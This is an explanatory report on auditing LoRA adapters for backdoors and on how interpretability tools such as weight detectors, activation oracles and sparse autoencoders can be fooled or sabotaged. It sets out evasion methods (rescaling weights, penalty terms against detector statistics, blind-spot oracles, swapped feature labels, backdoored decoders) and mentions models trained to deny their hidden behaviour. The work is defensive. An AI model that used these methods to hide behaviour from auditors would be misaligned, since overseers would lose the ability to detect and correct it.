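1. The researchers trained 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each made the model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a code that started with three secret digits.
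2. They set aside 100 of these adapters for testing.
3. They loaded each of the others together with one new rank-16 adapter, the interpreter, and asked, "What topic were you trained on?" They trained only the interpreter, and rewarded it for the correct topic.
4. They loaded the interpreter with each of the 100 test adapters and asked the same question.

Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3 4B, the interpreter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the same question without the interpreter and 1.38 for guessing the topic from the answers to 20 ordinary questions. The interpreter still scored 4.58–4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, a kind of trigger it had never been trained on.

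The interpreter couldn't find the triggers themselves. When Goel and colleagues trained one to report the three digits, it got none right in 100 attempts on any of five models. They compare the problem to reading a program that stores only the hash of a password. A reader can see what the program does when someone enters the password, but can't see the password. Bruno doesn't need the trigger, since knowing that an adapter has a hidden behaviour is reason enough to reject it.

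A more serious problem is that every adapter in this experiment had a hidden topic. The interpreter had no examples from which to learn to answer "none", so it might name a topic for a clean adapter too. The interpreter also works only on the kind of behaviour it was trained on. Another interpreter, trained to summarise the news stories that an adapter had learned, scored 4.22 on that task but only 1.22 on hidden topics, about the same as asking without an interpreter.

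More varied training might help. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a similar method that trains one interpreter on adapters with many kinds of behaviour, including some that make a model answer maths questions correctly only if the user gives a password.

### Reading the weights with a language model

An interpreter of this kind runs inside the model it describes, so the suspect adapter can affect its answers. De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues avoid this in *LoRAcles* (2026) by giving the adapter's weights to a separate language model as input. According to *LoRAcle*, the Hugging Face model card for one of these separate models, the model takes one vector for each rule in each corrected matrix, much as a language model normally takes one vector for each token of text. With 16 rules per matrix, 7 kinds of matrix and 48 layers, that makes 5,376 vectors.

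The researchers also found a way to produce training examples without inventing thousands of hidden behaviours. They trained many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trained the reader to answer questions about the documents from the adapters' weights. The reader's performance kept improving up to about 100,000 adapters.

LoRAcles got the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. The test is fairly demanding because, as *svd on weight differences for model auditing* explains, the models were trained not to confess when asked about their behaviour. LoRAcles were also the first tool with any real success at describing triggers that depend on meaning, such as a topic. But they often make things up, and they report only the most prominent changes, so they may miss a backdoor that accounts for 4% of an adapter's training data.

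In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover written task instructions from adapters that encode them. A program given only the weights picked the right instruction document out of 237 candidates for all 37 adapters tested. But a model trained to write out the instructions from the weights recovered almost none of the content. Running the adapter recovered 39–44% of the key instructions if its training had stored the document, but 1–2% if it had been trained only on examples of the behaviour. An attacker who poisons an adapter with mislabelled examples also trains it only on behaviour, so the backdoor is probably similarly hard to recover.

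In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read all the weights of a small network, without a base model for comparison. The training networks had harmless defects but no backdoors, and the model learned to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" To look for backdoors, they asked it 13 questions about each network and combined the answers into a score, which had an AUC of 0.93 on a standard kind of backdoor. At a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, the method also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

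The oracle could detect backdoors without having seen any, which is encouraging. But the networks had only about 2,000 weights each, while adapters often have millions. The researchers warn that feeding in weights this way becomes impractical beyond a few million.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. The Malspark scan found 5 malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Suppose 5 of these repositories instead had backdoored weights, and a detector caught all 5 but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. It would raise about 32,700 false alarms, so only about one flag in 6,500 would be correct.

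| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 655,000 | 1 in 131,000 |
| 1% | 32,700 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 0.01% | 327 | 1 in 66 |
| 0.00015% | 5 | 1 in 2 |

The prevalence is borrowed for illustration. The five real cases had poisoned chat templates, most of the repositories aren't adapters, and nobody knows how many adapters have backdoors. If the true number were 5,000, a 1% false-positive rate would be much more tolerable, because about one flag in eight would be correct.

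One person reviewing 32,700 flags at ten minutes each would need more than two and a half years. Worse, it isn't clear what the reviewer would do in those ten minutes, since a high score from a weight detector comes with no trigger to try and no text to read. The hub could run a slower test on the flagged adapters, such as Microsoft's trigger search, but this helps only if the two tests rarely misclassify the same adapters.

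No published experiment comes close to establishing the rates in the lower half of the table. To be reasonably sure that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.01%, testers would need to run it on about 30,000 varied clean adapters with no false alarms. Lelle had four clean adapters for the main experiment. Hubs have plenty of adapters to test on, but they can't be certain which are clean.

Detectors are more useful to someone choosing a single adapter. Suppose that one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor, and Bruno uses the detector with a 1% false-positive rate. If it flags his first choice, the chance that the adapter has a backdoor is only 9%. But he can pick another one, so a false alarm does him very little harm. A false alarm would harm Ana more if it led a hub to put a public warning on her adapter.

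### Attackers who know the detector

Antivirus programs largely avoid these false alarms when they use signatures, which are patterns of bytes copied from known malware. A harmless program is very unlikely to contain the same long pattern by chance. But a signature catches only code that somebody has already identified, and comparing new adapters with banned ones has the same limitation. The detectors in this section are meant to find backdoors that nobody has seen before, so they must rely on statistical differences, which attackers can try to remove.

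Both weight detectors, as written, are easy to fool because they measure BA and leave out the scale α/r. An attacker could divide every number in B by ten and make α ten times as large. The model would behave the same, but every norm would be a tenth as large, and Lelle's statistic would fall far below the threshold. The detectors can prevent this by simply multiplying BA by α/r before measuring it.

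Another way to evade detection is to put the backdoor in weights the detector doesn't examine. The detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examines only attention matrices, while the *LoRATK* attack adds a backdoor that changes only feed-forward matrices. If an attacker merged such a backdoor into a clean adapter at full strength, all 20 of the detector's measurements would stay the same. An attacker could also train several poisoned adapters with different seeds and publish the one with the lowest score. On Lelle's 7B model, every poisoned adapter trained with seed 1 scored below the highest-scoring clean one.

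A more determined attacker can include the detector in the training itself. Training normally minimises the errors on the attacker's examples. The attacker can add a penalty that grows as the adapter's measurements move away from those of clean adapters:

total = errors on the examples + λ × Σ(sⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is one of the detector's measurements, cⱼ is its average for clean adapters, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to hiding. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't hide this way. They suggest that hiding might make the backdoor less effective, but didn't test this.

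Kabra and colleagues did test something similar on their tiny networks. They compared their oracle with a formula that looks for a strong path through the attention matrices. These are the AUCs:

| Attacker's method | Formula | Weight oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard backdoor, trigger at the start | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, with penalties on the measured statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end, mostly bypassing attention | 0.52 | 0.74 |
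| Much weaker training on the backdoor | 0.45 | 0.77 |

Moving the trigger made the formula no better than guessing, while penalising the statistics hurt it less. The weaker backdoor was also well hidden, but it worked only 40–90% of the time. The oracle performed better under the changes of method. However, there were only about a dozen backdoored networks of each kind, and none of the attackers trained against the oracle.

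Adapter detectors have the same weakness. In *Z-PEFT* (2026), Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues describe a detector trained on a mixture of datasets, attacks, adapter types and ranks. It separated clean from backdoored adapters almost perfectly when they resembled its training set, and the researchers report that it also did well on unfamiliar ones. As Kabra and colleagues describe the results, however, doing well on familiar attacks did not mean the detector could catch new ones. Training on more kinds of backdoor is sensible, but attackers can keep inventing others.

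Keeping a detector secret would help only for a while. If a hub displays each result, an attacker can upload slightly different versions from several accounts until one passes. The hub could slow this down by delaying results for new accounts. It could also rescan old uploads whenever it gets a better detector, because an attacker can't train against a detector that doesn't exist yet.

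## Activation oracles and their blind spots

Weight-reading tools such as LoRAcles are designed to describe an adapter without running it. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations a model computes while processing a particular text. Bruno could run a suspect adapter, pass some of the activations to an oracle and ask whether the model is hiding anything. But an activation oracle is usually a LoRA adapter from a model hub, so he would be relying on a second adapter from someone he doesn't know.

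### How an oracle reads activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out the recipe that most later work follows. If Bruno's suspect adapter is for the model Qwen3-8B, he would use an oracle for that model like this:

1. He loads Qwen3-8B with the suspect adapter and runs it on a prompt.
2. He records the activations at one layer, often halfway through the model, for some or all of the tokens.
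3. He swaps the suspect adapter for the oracle's adapter. The base model stays the same.
4. He writes a new prompt, which contains the layer number, one placeholder for each recorded activation and his question, such as `Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the secret word?`
5. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder. The oracle then writes its answer.

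The addition happens after the oracle's second layer and follows this formula:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. Suppose h is (6, 8), which has length 10, and v is (0, 50). The formula shrinks v to (0, 10) and adds it to h, which gives (6, 18). If v were (0, 2), the result would be the same. The oracle therefore receives the direction of each activation but not its size.

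An ordinary model can't interpret vectors inserted this way, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle's adapter on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations. All the training activations came from the plain base model. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200 GPU-hours for Llama 3.3 70B.

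Recipes for activation oracles have changed since then. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a rank-16 oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that takes in activations from every layer and adds them at its own corresponding layers. It was trained on 288,000 examples, in 4,500 batches of 64.

### What oracles have found

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on models with planted secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, models followed encoded instructions, and the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, even when the comparison included prompting the model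 to reveal its secret.

These results are impressive because the oracles were not trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. The researchers also ran a base model and a fine-tuned version on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. From this, the oracle could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice.

Bruno could use the same subtraction on any adapter, but unless the trigger is present, a backdoor may leave nothing in the difference for an oracle to detect.

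Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and will answer even when they have little evidence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, adds that an oracle may infer something that the model under study never did. It also warns that oracles won't report everything in an activation, including things the user didn't think to ask about.

### Ways to tamper with an oracle

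An attacker can tamper with an oracle's repository in the same ways as any other adapter's. They could also do a lot of damage by editing the model card, because users rely on it to know which layer's activations to record. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on secret words. The oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from layer 48, three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% with activations from layer 32, halfway through. Changing "layer 48" to "layer 32" on the card would make the oracle nearly useless without altering its weights.

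Because a user might notice an oracle that fails at everything, an attacker would get more from one that answers most questions well but omits one particular thing. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* is the best evidence that such an oracle is possible, although nobody in the experiment was trying to make one.

### An accidental blind spot

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether an oracle reads a model better after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned 20 versions of Qwen3-8B, which they called subjects, each with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. For each word, two cooperative subjects gave helpful hints and two strict subjects refused attempts to extract it. One subject in each pair trained only on the word game, and the other on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary conversation.

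They then trained oracles on activations from these subjects and a base oracle on activations from plain Qwen3-8B. They used the same questions, answers and settings for every oracle, so only the source of the training activations differed.

The effect was clearest for cooperative subjects that had trained only on the game. The table shows the share of answers that named the secret word, averaged over the five words.

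| What the subject was doing | Base oracle | Oracles trained on subjects with other words | Oracle trained on a subject with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to attempts to extract the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed, neutral reply such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
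| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present the first row as an average over all five situations, but their detailed results show that it covers only the hints. The averages over all five are 64%, 35% and 14%.

Training on a subject's activations made every oracle worse, especially on the word that subject was hiding. When the subject gave a hint, scores fell 23 points on other words and 59 points on the subject's own word. When the subject gave neutral replies, scores fell so far on all words that there was almost no room for a larger drop on the subject's own.

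The selective loss was much smaller in the other settings. For cooperative subjects whose training included ordinary conversation, oracles named the word in 73% of the hint tests if they had trained on other words and 66% if they had trained on the same word. For strict subjects that trained only on the game, the figures were 39% and 37%. The setting with the largest loss is still plausible, since many publishers train an adapter on one narrow task and nothing else.

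The researchers also made subjects with two secret words, leaf and moon. When one of these subjects was giving hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" an average probability of 6.0% and "moon" 32.0%. The leaf oracle gave them 1.1% and 23.9%, and the moon oracle gave them 6.9% and 14.3%. Bersia and Gaintseva write that the moon oracle rated "moon" below "leaf", but these figures show the opposite. Each oracle's probability did fall most, relative to the base oracle's, for its own word. The leaf oracle's fell by 82% for "leaf" and 25% for "moon", while the moon oracle's fell by 55% for "moon" and rose slightly for "leaf". The blind spot therefore seems to come from the oracle's training.

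The last row of the first table shows that even the base oracle never named the word when the subject was answering an unrelated question, such as what 15 times 27 is. If an oracle can't find a secret that a model's whole training set is about unless the prompt is related to it, it will probably struggle to find a backdoor when the tester doesn't know the trigger.

### Whether the word was still there

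An oracle might fail because the secret word never reaches it, or because the word reaches it but the oracle doesn't output it. Bersia and Gaintseva used several methods to look for the word inside the oracle.

Probes trained on the oracle's own activations, near its last layer, predicted which of the five words the subject was hiding. When the subjects gave hints, the probes were right about 93% of the time for every fine-tuned oracle and 94% for the base oracle, compared with 20% for guessing. Passing the same activations through the oracle's output layer ranks all 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary. With a cooperative subject hiding "leaf", the word's median rank was 3 in the base oracle and 8,788 in the leaf oracle.

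The probe result is weaker than it looks because the researchers trained and tested each probe on activations from the same ten subjects. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise a subject by something other than the word. The researchers raise this problem themselves about similar probes on the subjects. Such recognition would help explain why the probes still scored 60–69% on unrelated questions, where no oracle ever named the word.

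In a more convincing experiment, the researchers switched off the oracle's adapter in six layers at a time and left the rest in place. With the adapter off in layers 18 to 23, the average probability of "leaf" in the leaf oracle rose from 14% to 29%, and that of "wave" in the wave oracle rose from 13% to 37%. All five oracles improved. Removing part of an adapter can't add information, so the oracles must already have had at least some of it and lost it before the output. But the researchers didn't repeat this with words the oracles could read well, so the same layers may do general damage as well as suppressing one word.

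The oracle's confidence would have given a user no warning. When the subject gave hints, the leaf oracle put 86% of its probability on its first choice, slightly more than the base oracle's 80%, while its probability for "leaf" was less than half the base oracle's. When the subject's replies were neutral, the moon oracle put 85% of its probability on its first choice and almost none on "moon".

Nobody has established why this happens. The oracles were adapters on plain Qwen3-8B, so they didn't inherit a tendency to withhold information from the subjects' weights. A likely explanation is that the leaf subject's activations carry traces of "leaf" throughout the oracle's training, but the correct answers are about other things, so the oracle learns to treat "leaf" as background noise.

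### From accident to sabotage

If that explanation is right, an attacker could build a blind oracle without writing any false answers. They would train a model to have the behaviour they wanted to hide, then pair its activations with the standard, honest questions and answers. A reviewer who read the training data would find nothing wrong. A provenance record would reveal the attack only if it included the hash of the model that supplied the activations. More directly, an attacker could also add examples that pair activations showing the hidden behaviour with answers denying it.

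No published work appears to demonstrate either attack. Bersia and Gaintseva used a single small model, and their oracles only partly lost the ability to report a harmless word. A deliberate attack might work better, since the attacker could train the oracle directly to omit something, or it might damage the oracle's other answers enough for users to notice. The closest deliberate example involves ordinary language models rather than oracles. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes backdoored models that ignore marked text, including planted security flaws in code they are reviewing.

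### Ordinary errors look much the same

Honest oracles miss so much that a user may not be able to recognise a dishonest one. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports tests of the publicly released Qwen3 oracles. The researchers were concerned about text inversion, which means that an oracle reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from those words. An oracle that does this may look perceptive while telling the user nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the text. The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text was no help:

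- The oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it. It produced the same handful of numbers whatever the problem was.
- A model changed its answer to suit the user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish these cases from ordinary ones.
- A logic puzzle lacked a key fact, and the oracle had to identify what was confusing the model. It failed.

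The oracles scored at or near chance on all three. They did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting a slight artificial push to a model's activations before it affected the text.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that part of this failure comes from the scoring. Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On a test of whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when flattery was present, and scoring by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83. This is a good explanation for yes-or-no questions, but it doesn't explain the poor results on the arithmetic task.

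An oracle that tends to answer "No" when asked about hidden behaviour would also suit a saboteur. Bruno can't tell from a single "No" whether the adapter is clean, the oracle is bad at the question, or somebody trained the oracle to deny the problem.

Tools that give longer explanations have the opposite fault of including unsupported details. A natural language autoencoder uses one network to describe an activation in words and a second to try to rebuild the activation from that description. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard training method, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. An alarming detail in such a tool's description of Ana's adapter is therefore not good evidence that the adapter is faulty or that someone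 has tampered with the tool.

### Tests with planted secrets

Testing an explainer on models whose secrets are known avoids much of this difficulty. Bruno can train a small adapter to hide a word, run it, and see whether the oracle names the word. He can also use other people's test models. Torrielli and colleagues trained and released 40 secret-word models for Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 3 27B, and tested four oracles on tasks of this kind. A community member had uploaded one of the four, so this was in effect a check of a downloaded oracle.

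The four oracles named the right word between 17% and 65% of the time, so a low score alone means little. Bruno should look for an oracle that does unusually badly on one secret. An oracle that normally gets 70% of questions right would get 7 or fewer out of 20 right for one word only about 0.1% of the time by chance, assuming the questions are independent. But some words are harder than others. In Bersia and Gaintseva's hint tests, oracles trained on other words got 83% for "flag" and only 49% for "leaf". Bruno should therefore compare two oracles on the same word rather than one oracle on two words.

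How Bruno questions an oracle also matters. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's stated confidence was useless. In one example, an oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Sampling 20 answers and counting how often the most common one came up worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If Bruno has a list of possible answers, he can have the oracle score each one, which more than doubled accuracy in the best case. Scoring the answers might also help expose a word that an oracle only partly suppresses.

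Repeated sampling guards better against guessing than against sabotage. Bauer and colleagues asked for a secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight samples agreed. This left 19% of the cases, but 94% of those were right, compared with 47% overall. But an oracle with a blind spot could be consistently wrong, and Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles often gave the wrong word with high confidence.

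The main weakness of planted secrets is that they only test for blind spots someone thinks of. A tester who tried the leaf oracle on "moon" and "flag" would have found it mediocre but missed its blind spot for "leaf". Attackers can also download the public test models and make sure their oracle passes. Bruno should therefore keep some test models private and plant the kind of behaviour he is worried about. For his injection classifier, he could poison a small adapter as Lelle did, run it with the trigger present and see whether the oracle reports anything odd. A pass would still be evidence only about backdoors similar to the one he planted.

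Testers can use the same method on other explainers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on 12 adapters that each hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The autoencoders' descriptions contained the right word at 14–27% of positions in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests more than single words, using stories and marketplace scenes built from fixed templates. Because the researchers know exactly what each activation can contain, they can check each claim in an explanation separately.

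### Comparison with other tools

Testers can find some faults without planting a secret. The critique presented at ICML recommends asking the oracle the same question with no activations at all. If the answer doesn't change, the oracle was relying on its own general knowledge. AObench, a set of tests by Bauer and colleagues, includes a similar check that takes activations from identical words in different contexts and measures whether the oracle's answers differ. Both checks would detect an oracle that ignores its input, but not one that ignores only a single topic.

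For a narrow question, Bruno can compare the oracle with a probe he trains himself on labelled examples. Using the probe doesn't require him to trust anyone else's weights, and it may be nearly as accurate. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on specific tasks, the oracles consistently matched probes but never clearly beat them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes an experiment that used both on models that denied having a hidden goal. The researchers inserted the answer "Yes" after the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and had an oracle read the resulting activations. They used the oracle's relative probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as its score, which avoids the problem of an oracle that nearly always answers "No". The research group Transluce had not released the oracle, so most outsiders couldn't have checked it.

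A second oracle is more flexible than a probe because it can answer open questions. If only one oracle's answers mention that an adapter promotes a particular medicine, Bruno can check by asking the model about medicines. But two oracles are only useful as a cross-check if they are fairly independent. Many publishers use the same recipe and training data, so a flaw in that data could give both oracles the same blind spot.

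### Retraining an oracle

Karvonen et al. and Bauer et al. have published their code, and Bauer et al. have also published their datasets, so Bruno can train his own oracle. Training one for Qwen3-8B would take 10 hours and cost about $20 at $2 an hour. He should take the activations from an official copy of the base model so that a rigged model can't supply them. He would still need to inspect the dataset, because retraining on poisoned examples would reproduce whatever they teach.

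He could then ask both oracles the same few thousand questions and look for topics on which only the downloaded one reports nothing. For a small model, though, he might as well delete the download and use his own oracle. Retraining is harder for new kinds of model. Torrielli and colleagues had to modify the training code before it would work on Qwen3.6-27B, which handles attention differently from the models the original oracles were built for.

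In a blog post also called *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that training an oracle on activations from many subjects might prevent blind spots, because no single secret would be present in all the training data. They haven't tested this. Until somebody does, the base model is the safer source of training activations, even for an oracle that will be used on a fine-tuned model.

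## Sparse autoencoders, feature labels and attribution methods

Bruno can check a sparse autoencoder in more detail than an activation oracle, because the autoencoder is a short calculation that turns an activation into a few active features, plus a list of labels for those features. An attacker can tamper with either part, and a check that protects one often doesn't protect the other.

### The calculation

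An autoencoder takes an activation x, works out how active each feature is, and then tries to rebuild x from the features:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, which leaves most features inactive. Each feature has a row in W_enc and a column in W_dec, and the column gives the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. Some versions omit the first b_dec or replace ReLU with a rule that keeps only, say, the 100 largest values.

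Suppose activations have two entries and the autoencoder has two features. (Real ones have many more features than entries.) Let W_enc and W_dec leave vectors unchanged, b_dec = (1, 2) and b_enc = (−0.5, −0.5). For x = (5, 2), subtracting b_dec gives (4, 0), and adding b_enc gives (3.5, −0.5). ReLU turns this into f = (3.5, 0), so only feature 1 is active. Adding b_dec back gives x̂ = (4.5, 2), and the squared error is 0.25.

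The usual quality scores measure reconstruction error and how few features are active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) reports that typically less than 1% of features are active on any input.

### What the user downloads

Google's Gemma Scope 2 is a set of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models. Hugging Face hosts the weights, in folders whose names give the layer and the number of features. A configuration records details such as the activation rule. Neuronpedia, a separate site, publishes the feature labels and the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Even if Google signed its folders, the signatures wouldn't cover those labels.

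To produce the labels, a program runs the base model on a large collection of text and picks out the passages where a feature is most active. A language model then describes what the passages have in common, and a second model often scores the description. Kim and colleagues object that language models are then checking each other's work with very little human oversight. They also cite research in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels.

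### Two swapped labels

In the example above, suppose feature 1 responds to deception and feature 2 to polite phrasing, and an attacker swaps their labels.

| | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error for x = (5, 2) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Active features | 1 | 1 |
| What the user reads | "Deception" | "Polite phrasing" |

The quality scores can't change, because neither equation contains a label. Searching the list for "deception" wouldn't help either, because the list still has one entry with that name.

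An attacker who can alter the weights but not Neuronpedia's labels can get the same result by swapping the two rows of W_enc, the two entries of b_enc and the two columns of W_dec. Then f becomes (0, 3.5) and x̂ is still (4.5, 2). Each genuine label is now attached to the wrong feature.

Bruno can catch both versions by reading the passages that most activate the feature. If the passages for "polite phrasing" are all about people lying to auditors, the label is wrong. He should find these passages by running the model on text he chose himself, because whoever swapped the labels on a website could have swapped the example passages too.

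Reading passages for every feature is impractical. At one minute each, an autoencoder with 262,144 features would take more than two years of full-time work. Bruno can check only the features his conclusion depends on. He should also run some plainly deceptive text and see which features activate, in case the attacker removed the "deception" label.

### Honest labels are often wrong

A wrong label is poor evidence of tampering. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inspected 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most had no clear pattern, so no short label could have been right. Of the other 45, 23 had accurate labels (11.5% of the sample) and 22 had inaccurate ones.

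The sample came from one layer of one model, and other autoencoders may be better. But if nearly half of the describable features have wrong labels by accident, an attacker could change a few more without anyone suspecting tampering. Bruno shouldn't rely on a wrong label, whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

Published scores don't establish that a feature label is accurate. Neuronpedia stores results from a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a label and some passages with marked tokens, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the way the software marks the tokens reveals many of the answers. On 500 features of GPT-2, a small older model, a rule that only counted the marks got 90% right, compared with 84% for the language models.

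Chen didn't find that the language models used this shortcut, so their scores may still reflect the labels, but a high score alone can't prove it. A fairer test cuts passages at random points and has a model predict from the label how active the feature will be on each token. Across 49 features, the average correlation with the true activity was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Swapping labels is a kind of shuffling, so Bruno could use this test to look for a swap. He would have to run it himself, because a stored score may have come from testing a different label than the one he downloaded.

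He could also generate new labels and compare them with the published ones. If each label requires reading 1,000 tokens, at 10 cents per million, all 262,144 would cost about $26, plus the cost of finding the passages. Kim and colleagues suggest using several language models and treating their agreement as a sign of reliability, but warn that the models may share biases.

Meng and colleagues use a different method that describes a feature from its column of W_dec, without using any passages. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's labels on 56% of well-labelled features sampled from across one autoencoder, which is too low for a single disagreement to mean much. They also trained it on Neuronpedia's labels, so it isn't fully independent of them.

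### Altered weights

As with a probe, an attacker can silence a feature by lowering its offset. In the toy example, changing the first entry of b_enc from −0.5 to −100 keeps feature 1 at zero. The rebuilt activation for x = (5, 2) is then b_dec, or (1, 2), and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 16. But if the feature would normally be active on one token in 10,000, and the error is 0.25 everywhere else, the average error rises by only 0.6%. A feature that never responds isn't suspicious in itself, because untampered autoencoders contain many "dead" features.

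*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that an altered autoencoder can also change what the model does. Some people use autoencoders to steer a model by turning features up or down and passing the rebuilt activation x̂ to the next layer. In that case, whoever controls the decoder weights W_dec controls part of what the later layers receive.

The researchers wanted models to add the harmless line `print("Hello World")` to any program. They first asked each model for programs containing that line, using 25 programming tasks and ten wordings of the request. They then inserted the autoencoder into the model and trained only the autoencoder's W_dec and output bias until the model produced the same programs without the request. They tested the result on 139 other tasks and repeated the experiment at nearly every layer.

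| Model | Programs with the added line (median over layers) | Largest rise in reconstruction error | Largest fall in "loss recovered" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 0.49% | None |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% | 4.17% | 16.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% | 2.78% | 0.5 points |

"Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when it runs on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder. The last two columns cover three layers per model. Only the Qwen autoencoders got noticeably worse, and a user would need the original's score to detect the drop. Anyone who has the original file can compare hashes instead.

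The altered Llama autoencoders did better than the originals on the programming tests, probably because the attack trained on correct programs. Llama passed 67.6% of the tests by itself, a median of 20.1% with an original autoencoder and 33.8% with an altered one. Someone choosing between the two by test score would therefore pick the backdoored autoencoder.

A version with a trigger was less reliable. It was supposed to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. At one Gemma layer, it added the line on 98.6% of tasks for 2024 and never for 2023. At the median layer, it behaved as intended in both years on only 9–14% of tasks, depending on the model.

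Rereading the passages that activate a feature would not reveal this attack, because the attack leaves W_enc and b_enc unchanged. Each feature still responds to the same texts, and its label is still right. Ahlers and colleagues recommend signatures and comparing the model's behaviour with and without the autoencoder, but tested neither.

The attack does nothing if Bruno only reads the features and lets the model continue with its original activation. If he wants to steer, he can add the reconstruction error back, as some researchers already do:

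output = W_dec f′ + b_dec + (x − x̂) = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

f′ is the list of features after the user's edits. If the user edits nothing, the output is exactly x, no matter how an attacker has altered W_dec. If the user turns up one feature, the attacker can influence the model only through that feature's column, though that column could still do harm. This follows from the algebra, but Ahlers and colleagues didn't test it.

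### Changing the text instead

An attacker who can't modify the autoencoder may still be able to change the input text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (EACL 2026), Li, Srinivas and colleagues searched for the single-token changes that would most alter the active features. Checking files can't prevent this attack because it changes only the input.

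An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives separate figures for two models. These are averages for replacing one token in a sentence of about 20 to 25 tokens:

| Effect of the change | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in overlap with the original active features | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Success at switching off a chosen feature | 86.4% | 84.8% |
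| Success at switching on a chosen feature | 59.2% | 61.3% |

For the last two rows, the researchers chose features that differed between the sentence and an unrelated one, so they knew that text could switch each feature on or off. When they targeted the features that responded most strongly to the sentence, they could switch off only about a third. This is somewhat reassuring for monitoring because strong responses seem harder to hide, although some of these features may be active on almost any text.

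The attacks seemed to have little effect on the models' internal representations. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect a broad property of each text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed at most 2.3 percentage points more cases on Llama and 1.5 on Gemma 2 9B. A simple probe may therefore detect one known property more reliably than an autoencoder, although these attacks were not designed to fool the probes.

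Even harmless edits changed which features were active. When one word was replaced with a synonym, 66% of the active features stayed active on Llama and 69% on Gemma 2 9B. But these edits never switched the individually chosen features on or off, so Bruno can put more trust in a few strong features than in the full list. He can also reword a suspicious text several times and see which features persist, since a carefully chosen token may lose its effect when the words around it change.

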